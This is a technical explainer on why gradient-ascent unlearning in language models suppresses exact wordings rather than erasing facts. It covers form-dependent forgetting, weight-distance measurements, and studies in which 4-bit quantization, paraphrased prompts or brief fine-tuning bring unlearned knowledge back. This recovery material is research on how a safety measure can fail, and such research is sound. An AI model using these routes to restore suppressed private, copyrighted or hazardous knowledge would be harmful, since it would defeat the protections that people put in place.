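# Why gradient-ascent unlearning suppresses exact wordings: the smallest-change argument

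## What is gradient-ascent unlearning, and what is the smallest-change argument?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and developers now also use it for copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. The most obvious method is to train a new model without the unwanted data, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest of the less expensive alternatives. It adjusts the model's weights (its learned numbers) to make the model worse at predicting the texts it should forget.

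Gradient-ascent unlearning makes the texts it targets improbable, but the model often still gives the facts in them when asked in other words. The smallest-change argument is one explanation. Many settings of the weights make a given string improbable, training stops at a setting close to where it began, and the close settings leave the fact in place. No single paper sets out the argument in full, and stating it precisely requires some technical setup.

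### From a text to a probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at a given layer and text position is called a hidden state. In the transformer, the usual design, each layer adds to the hidden state the outputs of an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hidden state as a running sum to which every layer adds an increment.

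After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the last hidden state. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the same formula with columns in place of rows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

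Suppose the text so far is "Stephen King was born in" and only three next tokens are possible: 1947 with a logit of 5, 1948 with 3, and 1950 with 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. When the model gives "1947" a probability of 86.7 percent, the loss is 0.14. At 1 percent it would be 4.6, and it has no upper limit. Ordinary training computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and changes the weights in the opposite direction.

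### The objective and its missing floor

GA steps along the gradient instead of against it. The forget set is a fixed list of pairs, each a prompt x and a continuation y, and training minimises

G(θ) = average of log p(y | x; θ) over the forget set,

where θ stands for all the weights and log p(y | x; θ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y. This is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped. In the toy example, pushing the logit of 1947 from 5 down to 0 while the others stay put cuts its probability to 4.2 percent and raises the loss to 3.17.

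*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of gradient-ascent unlearning to language models. Earlier work had mostly made image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats. Jang and colleagues took 200-token passages that the GPT-Neo models were known to reproduce and negated the training loss on them. They measured how often the model's top guess matched the next token and how much its own continuation overlapped with the original, and they counted a passage as forgotten once both scores fell below the average for text the models had never seen. Both scores compare the output with the exact string, so the stopping rule, like the loss, depended on the passage's wording.

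The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so neither does G. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) points out that plain GA has no stationary point, meaning no setting of the weights at which the push disappears. The slope of the objective with respect to the target token's logit is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the probability p approaches zero. The push is therefore strongest on text the model has already stopped predicting. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this ruined a model on TOFU, a benchmark of question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the data, GA came closest to its target at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. Practitioners therefore stop early, but the right moment varies from case to case, and the final weights depend on when they stop.

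Most versions add a retention term, which penalises changes in behaviour on a retain set of texts the model should go on handling as before:

minimise G(θ) + λR(θ),

with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, list two usual choices for R. One is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence there between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original model's, a measure of difference that is zero when the two agree. The term can bring training to rest at some compromise, though Zhang and colleagues saw GA deteriorate with a retain loss too.

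Negative preference optimization (NPO), their own proposal, replaces the unbounded objective of gradient ascent with one that has a lower bound. It gives each text less weight in the update as that text becomes less probable than it was under the original model. The parameter β controls how quickly the weight falls, and as β goes to zero, the NPO gradient becomes the gradient-ascent gradient.

### One fact in four forms

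*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses Stephen King's year of birth to show how a model can retain a fact after unlearning one wording of it. Suppose the forget set contains only the sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947" and, as in the paper, 1947 is a single token.

| Form | What the model receives | What a correct answer requires | Tokens in the forget set? |
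|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Stephen King was born in | 1947 | Yes, after this very prompt |
| Question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 | Yes, after a different prompt |
| Multiple choice | In which year was Stephen King born? A: 1947, B: 1952 | A | No |
| Spelled-out answer | Give Stephen King's year of birth one character at a time | 1, 9, 4, 7 | No |

GA lowers the probability of 1947 after the listed words. The objective has no term for the letter A or the four separate digits, which the model handles as different tokens with different rows in the unembedding. Forgetting is wording-bound when it holds for the first row of the table and weakens further down. Ye and colleagues call this form-dependent bias, and in their tests GA suppressed answers less on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones.

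Gradient ascent tends to suppress only the wording it is applied to, but not always. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, gave a small Llama model 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two compliant answers that differed only in phrasing. They trained it on the three kinds of answer in six different orders, then applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant phrasings. In four of the orders, only that phrasing became less likely, while in the other two, both did. The algorithm and the data were the same throughout, so any explanation of wording-bound forgetting has to account for the weights from which unlearning starts.

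### What would count as erasing the fact?

"Unlearning" can refer to two aims. One is suppression, which makes a model unlikely to produce a particular output. The other, older aim is to make the model behave like one retrained on everything except the forget set. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that achieving either aim does not guarantee the other. Information can stay in the weights after the model has come to output it only rarely, and a model that never saw a certain phone number can still produce it by generalising from other phone numbers.

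In the King example, a model retrained without one web page that gives his year of birth will very probably still answer 1947, because many other pages contain it. If that retrained model is the standard, unlearning has not failed when the unlearned model also answers the multiple-choice item correctly. Forgetting just the wording is a failure only if the forget set is meant to represent the fact itself, or if no other training text contains the fact. TOFU was built for the second case. Its profiles describe fictitious authors, so a model that never trained on them could not have learned about those authors elsewhere.

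GA can also miss the retrained model by going too far. A model with no information about King's birth would still spread its guesses over plausible years. If sixty years looked equally likely, the model would give 1947 a probability of 1.7 percent, which is a loss of 4.1, and GA would keep raising the loss beyond that. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore reject low answer probability as evidence of equivalence to retraining, and they class both GA and NPO as suppression of output likelihood. Ren and colleagues differ mostly in the labels they use. They class both methods as removal because that is what the designers intended, but conclude that GA suppresses in practice.

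A retention term does not close the gap. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write retraining as minimising the loss on the retain set, and GA with retention as minimising that same loss minus ρ times the loss on the forget set. The two coincide only at ρ = 0, when there is no ascent at all. For linear regression they solve for the difference exactly. With a single example to forget, the unlearned model's prediction on it departs from the retrained model's by

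ρk / (1 − ρk) × (the retrained model's error on that example),

where k measures how far the example stands out from the retained data, and the formula holds while ρk is below 1. Take k = 0.5. At ρ = 1 the departure equals the retrained model's error, so the error doubles. At ρ = 1.8 the departure is nine times the error. Zhao and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that unlearned models with the retrained model's forget loss, or with similar weights, could still behave very differently from it. Weight distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between two sets of weights) is thus a poor certificate of forgetting. The smallest-change argument needs it for a narrower job, which is to predict where training stops.

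*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single gradient-ascent step on one training point meets a formal standard of success in linear predictors and two-layer networks. Intuitively, training has made the loss on that point too small, and one step upward undoes some of the overfitting. Language models are very different from this setting, and they also learn in stages. For staged training, Yu and colleagues prove a negative result in a linear model. Two models that saw the same data in opposite orders diverge exponentially fast under gradient ascent, so at most one can stay close to the retrained model.

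Here, erasing a fact means making it unavailable in every wording. This is stricter than suppressing one string. It also differs from matching a model retrained without the deleted examples, because that model may have learned the fact from other data.

### The argument in four premises

Let B be the set of weight settings that push each listed continuation's probability below some threshold while leaving behaviour on the retain set roughly unchanged. Let E be the settings in B that also erase the fact.

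1. *The objective constrains only the listed sequences.* This can be read off the formula for G. A retention term adds constraints on the retain set but none on other wordings of the forgotten fact, which change only because they share weights with the listed text. What needs testing is the consequence: does forgetting follow the wording as the argument predicts?
2. *Training stops near the starting weights.* Since GA has no floor, this is a claim about practice, about small learning rates, few steps and retention terms. The test is whether gradient ascent does settle for a small weight change.
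3. *The nearest settings in B differ from the start by a local change near the output.* Two questions bear on this: why breaking an exact continuation should be cheap, and whether the weight changes found in unlearned models sit in the late layers.
4. *The settings in E lie farther away.* Here the question is whether erasing a fact takes a larger change, as it might if many layers take part in storing it.

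If all four hold, training that stops soon after it reaches B stops short of E, and the fact survives in other wordings.

Every setting in E is also in B, so the nearest point of E can never be closer than the nearest point of B. This establishes part of the fourth premise, but the argument also needs a gap wide enough that ordinary training, which overshoots the threshold by some margin, does not cross it by accident. The second premise also has a weakness, because gradient ascent follows the local slope and does not search for the nearest point of B. "Training stops close by" and "training finds the smallest change" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other.

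### Three meanings of "local"

The word "local" in the third premise can mean three things, and discussions of unlearning slide between them.

A change is local in weights if it alters only a small part of the network, such as a few late layers or one row of the unembedding. Unlearning does not depend on picking the right part. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues review, changing randomly chosen regions worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly stored the knowledge.

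A change is local in inputs if it takes effect only on prompts that resemble the forget set. The same survey describes GA-unlearned models whose hidden states for forgotten TOFU questions cluster separately from those for retained questions and for questions the models never saw. Putting a forgotten question next to an ordinary one spoiled the answer to the ordinary one. The models could evidently still detect the forgotten material, and detecting it triggered the failure.

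Locality in output tokens means that the change lowers the scores of a few particular tokens, such as 1947, but not the score of the letter A, which could convey the same answer.

(Yu and colleagues use the word in yet another sense. Their "local unlearning" is any method that uses only gradients from the forget set, wherever in the network the change lands.)

A change can be local in weights, in output tokens or in inputs, and none of these implies the others. Lowering the logit of 1947 by editing its row in the unembedding is local in weights and in output tokens, but not in inputs, because the edited row also affects the prediction after "India became independent in". A small change spread over every layer could be local in inputs alone, if it affected only sentences about King's birth.

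The two kinds of patch should also produce different results on the items in the table above. Editing the row for 1947 should hurt performance on both the sentence and the plain question, since both need that token, but not on the multiple-choice item. A patch that responds only to the listed sentence should leave performance on the plain question intact too.

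## Does gradient ascent settle for a small weight change?

The second premise of the smallest-change argument seems plausible because of a stronger claim, that training finds the nearest weights that meet its goal. That claim has been proven for some kinds of training, but not for GA, so we have to measure how far GA moves the weights.

### The closest solution in linear regression

Take a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, and give it more weights than training examples. Write the examples as the rows of a matrix X and the correct answers as a vector y. Gradient descent on the squared error starts from weights θ₀ and repeats the update

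θ ← θ − ηXᵀ(Xθ − y),

where η is the learning rate. If no row of X is a combination of the others, infinitely many weight settings fit the data exactly. With a small enough η, descent converges to the one closest to θ₀ in Euclidean distance. Call it θ*. The proof takes three steps.

1. Each update is a weighted sum of the rows of X, so the total change θ* − θ₀ is one too.
2. Let θ′ be any other exact solution. Then X(θ′ − θ*) = y − y = 0, so θ′ − θ* is at right angles to every row of X, and therefore to θ* − θ₀.
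3. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖θ′ − θ₀‖² = ‖θ* − θ₀‖² + ‖θ′ − θ*‖². The other solution is farther away.

For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs 5 on the input (1, 2), and the target is 0. The weight changes must satisfy Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ = −5. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so descent ends at the change (−1, −2), which has length 2.24. Changing only the first weight would also work, but that change, (−5, 0), has length 5.

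Gradient descent makes no unnecessary weight changes here because it never moves the weights in a direction that leaves all the training outputs unchanged. If the same were true of unlearning, any part of the weights that affected only other wordings of a fact would not change.

### What carries over to neural networks

In a neural network, the gradients change as the weights move, so the proof no longer holds. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) proves an approximate version for squared error, under two conditions on the Jacobian, the matrix in which each row is the gradient of the model's output on one training example. Within a ball around the starting weights, the Jacobian must stretch every combination of examples by a factor between α and β, with α above zero, and it must vary little from place to place. The ball's radius is four times the initial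 error divided by α.

Under these conditions, the error shrinks to zero at a steady percentage rate. The path the weights take is at most 4β/α times as long as the distance from the start to the nearest exact solution, so the weights never get farther from the start than that. A smaller learning rate reduces the factor to β/α.

How close the final distance is to the minimum therefore depends on the ratio of β to α. If β is ten times α, the first bound allows a final distance forty times the smallest possible. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that adding examples can raise this ratio but never lower it. Near-duplicates are especially harmful because two almost identical sentences have almost parallel gradients, which push α toward zero. Nobody has shown that a large language model and a realistic forget set meet the conditions.

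### Ascent has no target to reach

A more basic obstacle is that both results describe training toward finite targets, and GA has none. The closest well-studied case is classification with the logistic loss, which approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews this case for linear models and certain simple networks. Their weights grow without limit and only the direction of the weights settles, sometimes extremely slowly, so there is no end point from which to measure the distance to the start.

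GA is even less orderly. Its push on the weights grows as training proceeds, whereas in ordinary classification the push fades. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target (a vector with 1 for the listed token and 0 for every other). Ascent moves along this gradient, so it pushes the listed token's logit down by 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and pushes each other logit up in proportion to its own token's probability. In the toy example with Stephen King's year of birth, the probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent for 1947, 1948 and 1950 give pushes of −0.133, +0.117 and +0.016, so most of the upward push goes to 1948, the second most likely year.

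The push on the listed token is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Ascent on memorised text therefore starts slowly and speeds up. The effect is large even in a very simple model with two possible tokens, where the difference z between their logits is linear in the weights and the input has length 1. If training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the steps are tiny, the time needed to lower z from z₀ to z₁ is

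(z₀ − z₁) + (e^z₀ − e^z₁).

The text's probability takes 102.6 units of time to fall from 99 percent to 50 percent, then 5.6 units to fall from 50 percent to 1 percent. A developer who waits for the text to become improbable therefore sees little change for most of the run and then has only a short time to stop.

With a single text in this model, stopping on time would still give the smallest change, because every gradient points the same way and the weights move in a straight line. This no longer holds if there is a second text that starts at 50 percent and has an input at right angles to the first. By the time the first text has fallen from 99 percent to 1 percent, the second has been pushed down at nearly full strength for 108 units of time. Its logit difference is about −107, although −4.6 would have been enough. The weights have moved about 108, while the smallest change that brings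 both texts to 1 percent has length 10.3.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO, say this linear divergence is a main reason GA ruins models. *Simplicity Prevails*, a later paper that revisits NPO, also faults GA-type methods for reversing the learning process without controlling how far the model departs from its pretrained state. The number of steps, the learning rate and any retention term therefore determine how far the model moves.

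A retention term partly supplies the limit that gradient ascent lacks. For small weight changes, the Kullback–Leibler version grows with the square of the change, so its gradient grows in proportion to the change. The ascent gradient is roughly constant once a text has become improbable. The two gradients can therefore balance at a finite distance, and doubling the retention strength λ roughly halves that distance. But the retention term only resists changes that alter behaviour on the retain set, so ascent can continue in directions that don't.

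### Smallest in which norm?

"Closest" also depends on how distance is measured. So far distance has meant the Euclidean (L2) norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the weight changes, and the maximum norm takes only the largest of them. In the two-weight example, where the output has to fall from 5 to 0, each norm gives a different smallest change.

| Change to the two weights | L1 | L2 | Maximum |
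|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 3 | **2.24** | 2 |
| (−1.67, −1.67) | 3.33 | 2.36 | **1.67** |
| (0, −2.5) | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Plain gradient descent gives the result in the first row. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Each weight then moves by about the learning rate per step, whatever the size of its gradient, and by almost exactly that amount on the first step. In the example, Adam moves both weights equally and gives the result in the second row.

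Llama-3.2-1B has about 1.24 billion weights. If a step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ moves every weight by 10⁻⁵, the total L2 distance is 10⁻⁵ times the square root of 1.24 billion, or about 0.35. A plain gradient step at the same learning rate, with a gradient of length 1, covers a distance of 10⁻⁵, which is about 35,000 times smaller. So we can infer little about distance from the learning rate unless we also know the optimizer.

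A test of relearning, which means fine-tuning an unlearned model to bring the forgotten material back, shows the same thing. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested a model unlearned by RMU, a method that scrambles hidden states on the forget texts. It measured recovery by extraction strength, which is 1 if the model can produce an answer unaided and 0 if it cannot complete any of it. One pass over the forget and retain data with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ raised the score from 0.035 to 0.461. Plain stochastic gradient descent, at ten times that rate, left it at 0.035.

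Adam also changes the slow start described above. It divides by the gradient's typical size, which cancels the gradient's overall scale, so the first steps on memorised text are as large as any others. Within a batch, however, the texts the model already predicts badly still contribute most to the direction of the step.

Plain gradient descent does not always favour the L2 norm either. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) solve the case of diagonal linear networks, in which each effective weight is built from products of two trainable ones. Fine-tuning these networks minimises a penalty that resembles either L2 or L1, which favours changing few features, depending on how large the weights were at the start and how pretraining changed them. In some regimes, the penalty is smaller for changing features that pretraining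 made strong than for changing features it left weak. This setting is far from unlearning, since the networks train to zero squared error on a new task, but it shows that the history of the weights can determine which changes count as small. The order of earlier training also mattered in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

### The nearest model and the simplest model

If the standard is a model retrained without the forget set, there is no reason to expect that model to be the nearest one to the original. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) work this out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* for models with enough weights to fit all their training data exactly.

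Such a model already fits the retained data. If that is the only requirement, the smallest sufficient change is no change, and the model keeps everything it learned from the forget set. Block and colleagues therefore define the goal as the simplest model that fits the retained data, for instance the one with the smallest weights.

Training a two-weight model on a retained example with input (1, 0) and answer 1, and a forget example with input (0, 1) and answer 3, gives the weights (1, 3). The nearest model that fits the retained example is (1, 3) itself, while the simplest is (1, 0), at a distance of 3. GA on the forget example's squared error doesn't move the weights from (1, 3), because the error and its gradient are both zero there. After a small nudge to the second weight, GA settles at neither model: from 2.9 it lowers the weight past 0 without end, and from 3.1 it raises the weight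 without end. Block and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that ascent encourages the model to misfit the forget set, which is different from forgetting it.

They also prove that when a model fits all its data exactly, any update made from loss gradients on the forget and retain sets is zero, however the gradients are rescaled, apart from any random noise the method adds. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, because cross-entropy reaches its minimum only at a probability of 1, which would take infinite logits. At p = 0.99 the gradient is small but not zero, and Adam turns a small gradient into a full-sized step, so in practice GA does change the weights. The theorem is still relevant because the loss around a memorised text contains very little information about what weights a model trained without that text would have.

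Their own algorithm uses the gradients of the model's outputs, which do not vanish when the loss does. It changes the weights only in directions at right angles to these gradients on the retained examples, and looks for the simplest model it can reach that way. In the toy case, only the second weight can move, and the algorithm sets it to 0. For nonlinear models they also penalize large weight changes, even though the goal is the simplest model, because the right-angle condition protects the retained outputs only near the starting weights.

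### What 4-bit rounding does to unlearned models

Much of the evidence that unlearning makes small weight changes comes from quantization, which developers often use to save memory by storing a finished model's weights at low precision. In the simplest scheme, a block of weights shares a step size Δ, equal to the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 2^(N−1) for N bits, and each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of Δ. If the largest weight is 0.08, then Δ is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.0231 becomes 0.02 at 4 bits. If unlearning had first moved it to 0.02307, it would still become 0.02, so quantization would erase the change.

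In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind NPO) tested this on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels as forget sets. They applied GA and NPO with and without retention terms, then rounded the models' weights. With a retention term, the unlearned models kept on average 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, as one would expect if the weight changes were large enough to survive 8-bit rounding but too small to survive 4-bit rounding.

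On the Harry Potter books, for example, GA with a Kullback–Leibler retention term cut the model's score for reproducing the text verbatim from 99.8 to 13.0. Rounding raised the unlearned model's score to 75.6. The original model scores 85.3 after the same rounding, so the unlearned model reached 89 percent of the original's score when both were rounded.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small changes to the settings that developers choose. The TOFU benchmark uses peak learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and MUSE uses 10⁻⁵. Llama 3 8B was pretrained at a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 30 to 600 times larger. Fine-tuning normally uses smaller steps than pretraining, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates how unusual unlearning is.

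Direct measurements of the weights agree with the rounding results. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 before and after ten epochs of GA with a retention term, using AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The weights changed by 0.00003 on average and by 0.0165 at most, and 83 percent of them were identical bit for bit. When rounded to 4 bits, at least 99.9 percent of the weights had the same value before and after.

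The 4-bit result uses a very wide step of 0.268, which Mishra and Mehreen derive from the range of weights across the whole model. Practical quantizers work block by block with narrower steps, so the 8-bit setting, with a step of 0.0167, is probably a better guide to ordinary 4-bit rounding. The overlap there was still 99 percent. The number format may partly explain why 83 percent of the weights were unchanged. Mishra and Mehreen trained with bfloat16, which has two to three significant digits, so neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If they saved the weights in that format, many small changes would have disappeared. The 83 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that GA leaves most of the network unchanged.

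The same model shows that a small weight change can change behaviour a lot. Unlearning cut its score on questions about the retained news articles from 53.9 to 0.7, and 4-bit rounding restored the score to 49.0.

Later work deliberately controls the size of the change. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and add to each weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. Restricting the update this way let them train at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴ without ruining the model, and the larger changes survived 4-bit rounding better. The update has low rank, meaning that it combines few independent directions, but it changes individual weights by large amounts. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, make forgetting more robust by confining GA to a few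 selected layers.

Whether a change survives rounding therefore depends on how far each weight moved, and is weak evidence of the total distance. For the same L2 distance, a change survives better when it is concentrated in fewer weights. A distance of 0.875 spread evenly over 1.24 billion weights changes each one by 0.000025, or by ten times that if only one weight in a hundred changes.

### Distances from the original weights

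Chen and colleagues report that GA moved the weights of Llama-3.2-1B by 0.875, averaged over forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 percent of TOFU. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, two or three Adam steps in a constant direction would move them as far. Selective pruning, which zeroes the neurons that respond more to the forget set than to the retain set, moved the weights by 120.6.

These L2 distances are not divided by the number or size of the weights, which limits the comparisons they support. A larger model will show a larger distance for the same change per weight. Pruning is a special case because deleting a weight moves it by its full value, so the distance mainly reflects how big the deleted weights were. As a rough normalisation, if a typical weight is about 0.02, the full weight vector of the 1B model has a length of around 700. By that estimate, GA moved the vector by about 0.1 percent of its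 length, and pruning moved it by 17 percent.

The retrained model is a more natural basis for comparison. Chen and colleagues list its distance from the original model next to the distances for GA alone and for GA with a loss on the retain set. In the table, utility is a combined score for performance on retained material.

| Forget set | Method | Distance | Extraction strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
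| 1% | GA | 0.36 | 0.187 | 0.594 |
| | GA with retention | 0.31 | 0.178 | 0.587 |
| | Retrained | 2.78 | 0.069 | 0.598 |
| 5% | GA | 0.94 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| | GA with retention | 0.61 | 0.108 | 0.467 |
| | Retrained | 2.98 | 0.063 | 0.598 |
| 10% | GA | 1.31 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| | GA with retention | 0.77 | 0.082 | 0.442 |
| | Retrained | 3.26 | 0.060 | 0.593 |

Gradient ascent moved the weights between 13 and 40 percent as far as the distance from the original model to the retrained one. This supports the second premise, but less strongly than it seems to, because two training runs on the same data in a different order also end up some distance apart. An unknown part of the gap between the original and retrained models is therefore unrelated to forgetting.

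GA moved larger models much further from their original weights. When the task was to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, GA moved the 7-billion-weight Zephyr by 25.7 and the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 by 288.5, and both models fell to roughly the level of guessing on a general knowledge test. At a fixed change per weight, distance grows with the square root of the number of weights, so going from 1.24 to 14 billion weights would increase it by a factor of about 3.4. It grew more than 300-fold, so size alone cannot account for the increase. Distance alone does not explain the collapse either, because when Chen and colleagues added random noise of length 202 to the Qwen model, its score on the same test fell only from 0.788 to 0.778.

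Researchers disagree about whether an unlearned model's distance from its original weights indicates how thoroughly it has forgotten. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Fine-tuning on retained data alone raised accuracy on the forgotten examples from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. A classifier retrained from scratch stayed at 50 percent under the same treatment. Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties predicted resistance to this recovery: the L2 distance from the original weights, and linear mode connectivity, which describes how the loss behaves along a straight line between the original and unlearned weights. They then designed unlearning methods around these properties.

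Chen and colleagues find a much weaker link in language models. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and the amount recovered in relearning was −0.36. (A value of −1 would mean that the farther a model had moved, the less it recovered, without exception.) The correlation was −0.78 for their own score, which measures whether the weights that changed most matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They judge a weight's importance by its size and by how active its input is on each set. Because they had also built a pruning method on the same principle, they repeated the comparison without that method's models. The correlations were then −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for their score.

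The missing normalisation also matters here, because pooling a 1B and a 3B model ranks distances from two different scales together. The correlation with distance is stronger within the 1B model alone, at −0.56, but only −0.17 within the 3B model. The sample also splits into two clusters, with pruned models at distances of about 80 to 190 and all others below 4, so much of any correlation comes from the difference between the clusters. Plain GA appears to be missing, since Chen and colleagues excluded collapsed models and 30 models are only enough to cover five of the six methods.

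Their comparison at nearly equal distance avoids most of these problems. Two pruned versions of the 1B model lay 120.1 and 122.8 from the original. Relearning raised extraction strength by 0.144 in one and 0.049 in the other, so the choice of weights made a threefold difference. Linear mode connectivity did no better as a predictor. It could not rank the 42 healthy models they made by methods other than selective pruning, because the loss showed no bump on the straight line between any of them and the original.

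### Small by choice, and not the smallest

The measured weight changes may be small because developers keep them small, rather than because GA has a built-in tendency toward small changes. Developers pick low learning rates, stop after a few epochs and add retention terms, all to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation for their quantization results.

The evidence largely supports the objection. Plain GA collapsed in their experiments, and 4-bit rounding did not bring the text back, so the changes were by then too large to round away. Their proposed remedy makes larger changes by raising the learning rate to between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, and updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. With a Kullback–Leibler retention term, GA then scored 16.6 on verbatim reproduction of the Harry Potter text at full precision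 and 16.4 at 4 bits. In one variant, the larger changes also lowered the score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2.

The second premise can still hold, because human caution will keep the weights near their starting values as well as a mathematical guarantee would, but the scope of the conclusion changes. If the argument is right, forgetting is tied to exact wordings because of how people run GA, and larger steps should weaken that tie.

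The experiments with higher learning rates provide an early, imperfect check. MUSE measures how well a model reproduces the books verbatim and how well it answers questions about them. Zhang and colleagues tried four combinations of method and retention term on the books, and higher rates lowered the verbatim score or kept it at zero in all four. The question-answering score fell in only one combination. It barely moved in another, rose from 27.4 to 31.2 in the third and rose from 22.7 to 37.8 in the fourth. Larger steps therefore suppressed the exact text more, mostly without making the model forget more of the content. However, the retrained model scores 28.9 on the same questions, so in most of these cases there was little left to forget, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved in total.

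The stronger claim, that GA finds the smallest sufficient change, has less support. In the TOFU results, GA never stopped just past the point of suppression. On the 1 percent forget set it stopped too early, with an extraction strength of 0.187 against 0.069 for the retrained model. On the larger sets it continued far past that point and reduced the model's utility to zero. Adding a retention term on the 10 percent set gave a better result with a smaller change. Extraction strength fell to 0.082 and utility stayed at 0.442, over a distance of 0.77 compared with 1.31 for plain GA.

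GA with retention may come nearer to the smallest weight change that suppresses the listed continuations, but none of these studies measures how near. Measuring that would require an independent estimate of this smallest change, for the same model and forget set, to compare with the size of the change made in training.

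## Why is breaking an exact continuation cheap?

The third premise of the smallest-change argument is that the nearest weights that break the listed continuations differ from the original ones by a local change near the output. A small change there can be enough. A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state and the token's row of the unembedding, so a small change to that row can lower the logit a lot. It is harder to show that the smallest sufficient change lies near the output, because when every layer is free to change, the smallest change is usually spread across all of them.

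### The smallest edit to one row

Let h be the last hidden state after "Stephen King was born in", and let w be the unembedding row for 1947, so that the token's logit is w · h. We want the smallest change δ to this row that lowers the logit by m, which means δ · h = −m. Only the part of δ that lies along h affects the dot product. Any part at right angles to h makes δ longer and does nothing to the logit. The smallest change therefore points directly against h:

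δ = −m h / |h|², with length m / |h|.

Suppose the model gives 1947 a probability of 0.9 and we want to lower it to 0.1. If the other logits stay fixed, the odds must fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, so m is ln 81, or 4.39. If |h| is 20, the edit has length 0.22. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrative and were not measured from any model.

Making the token another hundred times rarer only about doubles the length of the edit. Lowering its probability from 0.9 to 0.001 requires m = 9.10 and an edit of length 0.46.

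Longer hidden states make the edit cheaper. Llama 2 models normalise the hidden state just before the unembedding, as *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) describes. This step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives it a length of √d, where d is the number of entries. In the 7-billion-weight model d is 4,096, so the length is 64 and the edit shrinks to 0.069. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the row itself is about 1.3 long, and the edit changes it by some 5 percent. (A learned rescaling of the entries follows the normalisation, so real lengths differ from 64 and vary somewhat between prompts.)

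Gradient ascent moves the row in the same direction. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which the hidden states stay fixed and only the unembedding trains. Every step adds a multiple of h to every row, so the rivals' rows move too, and an even smaller edit is enough to break the continuation. With a single rival, lowering 1947 by 2.20 and raising the rival by 2.20 also changes the odds by a factor of 81, but the combined edit has length 0.16 instead of 0.22.

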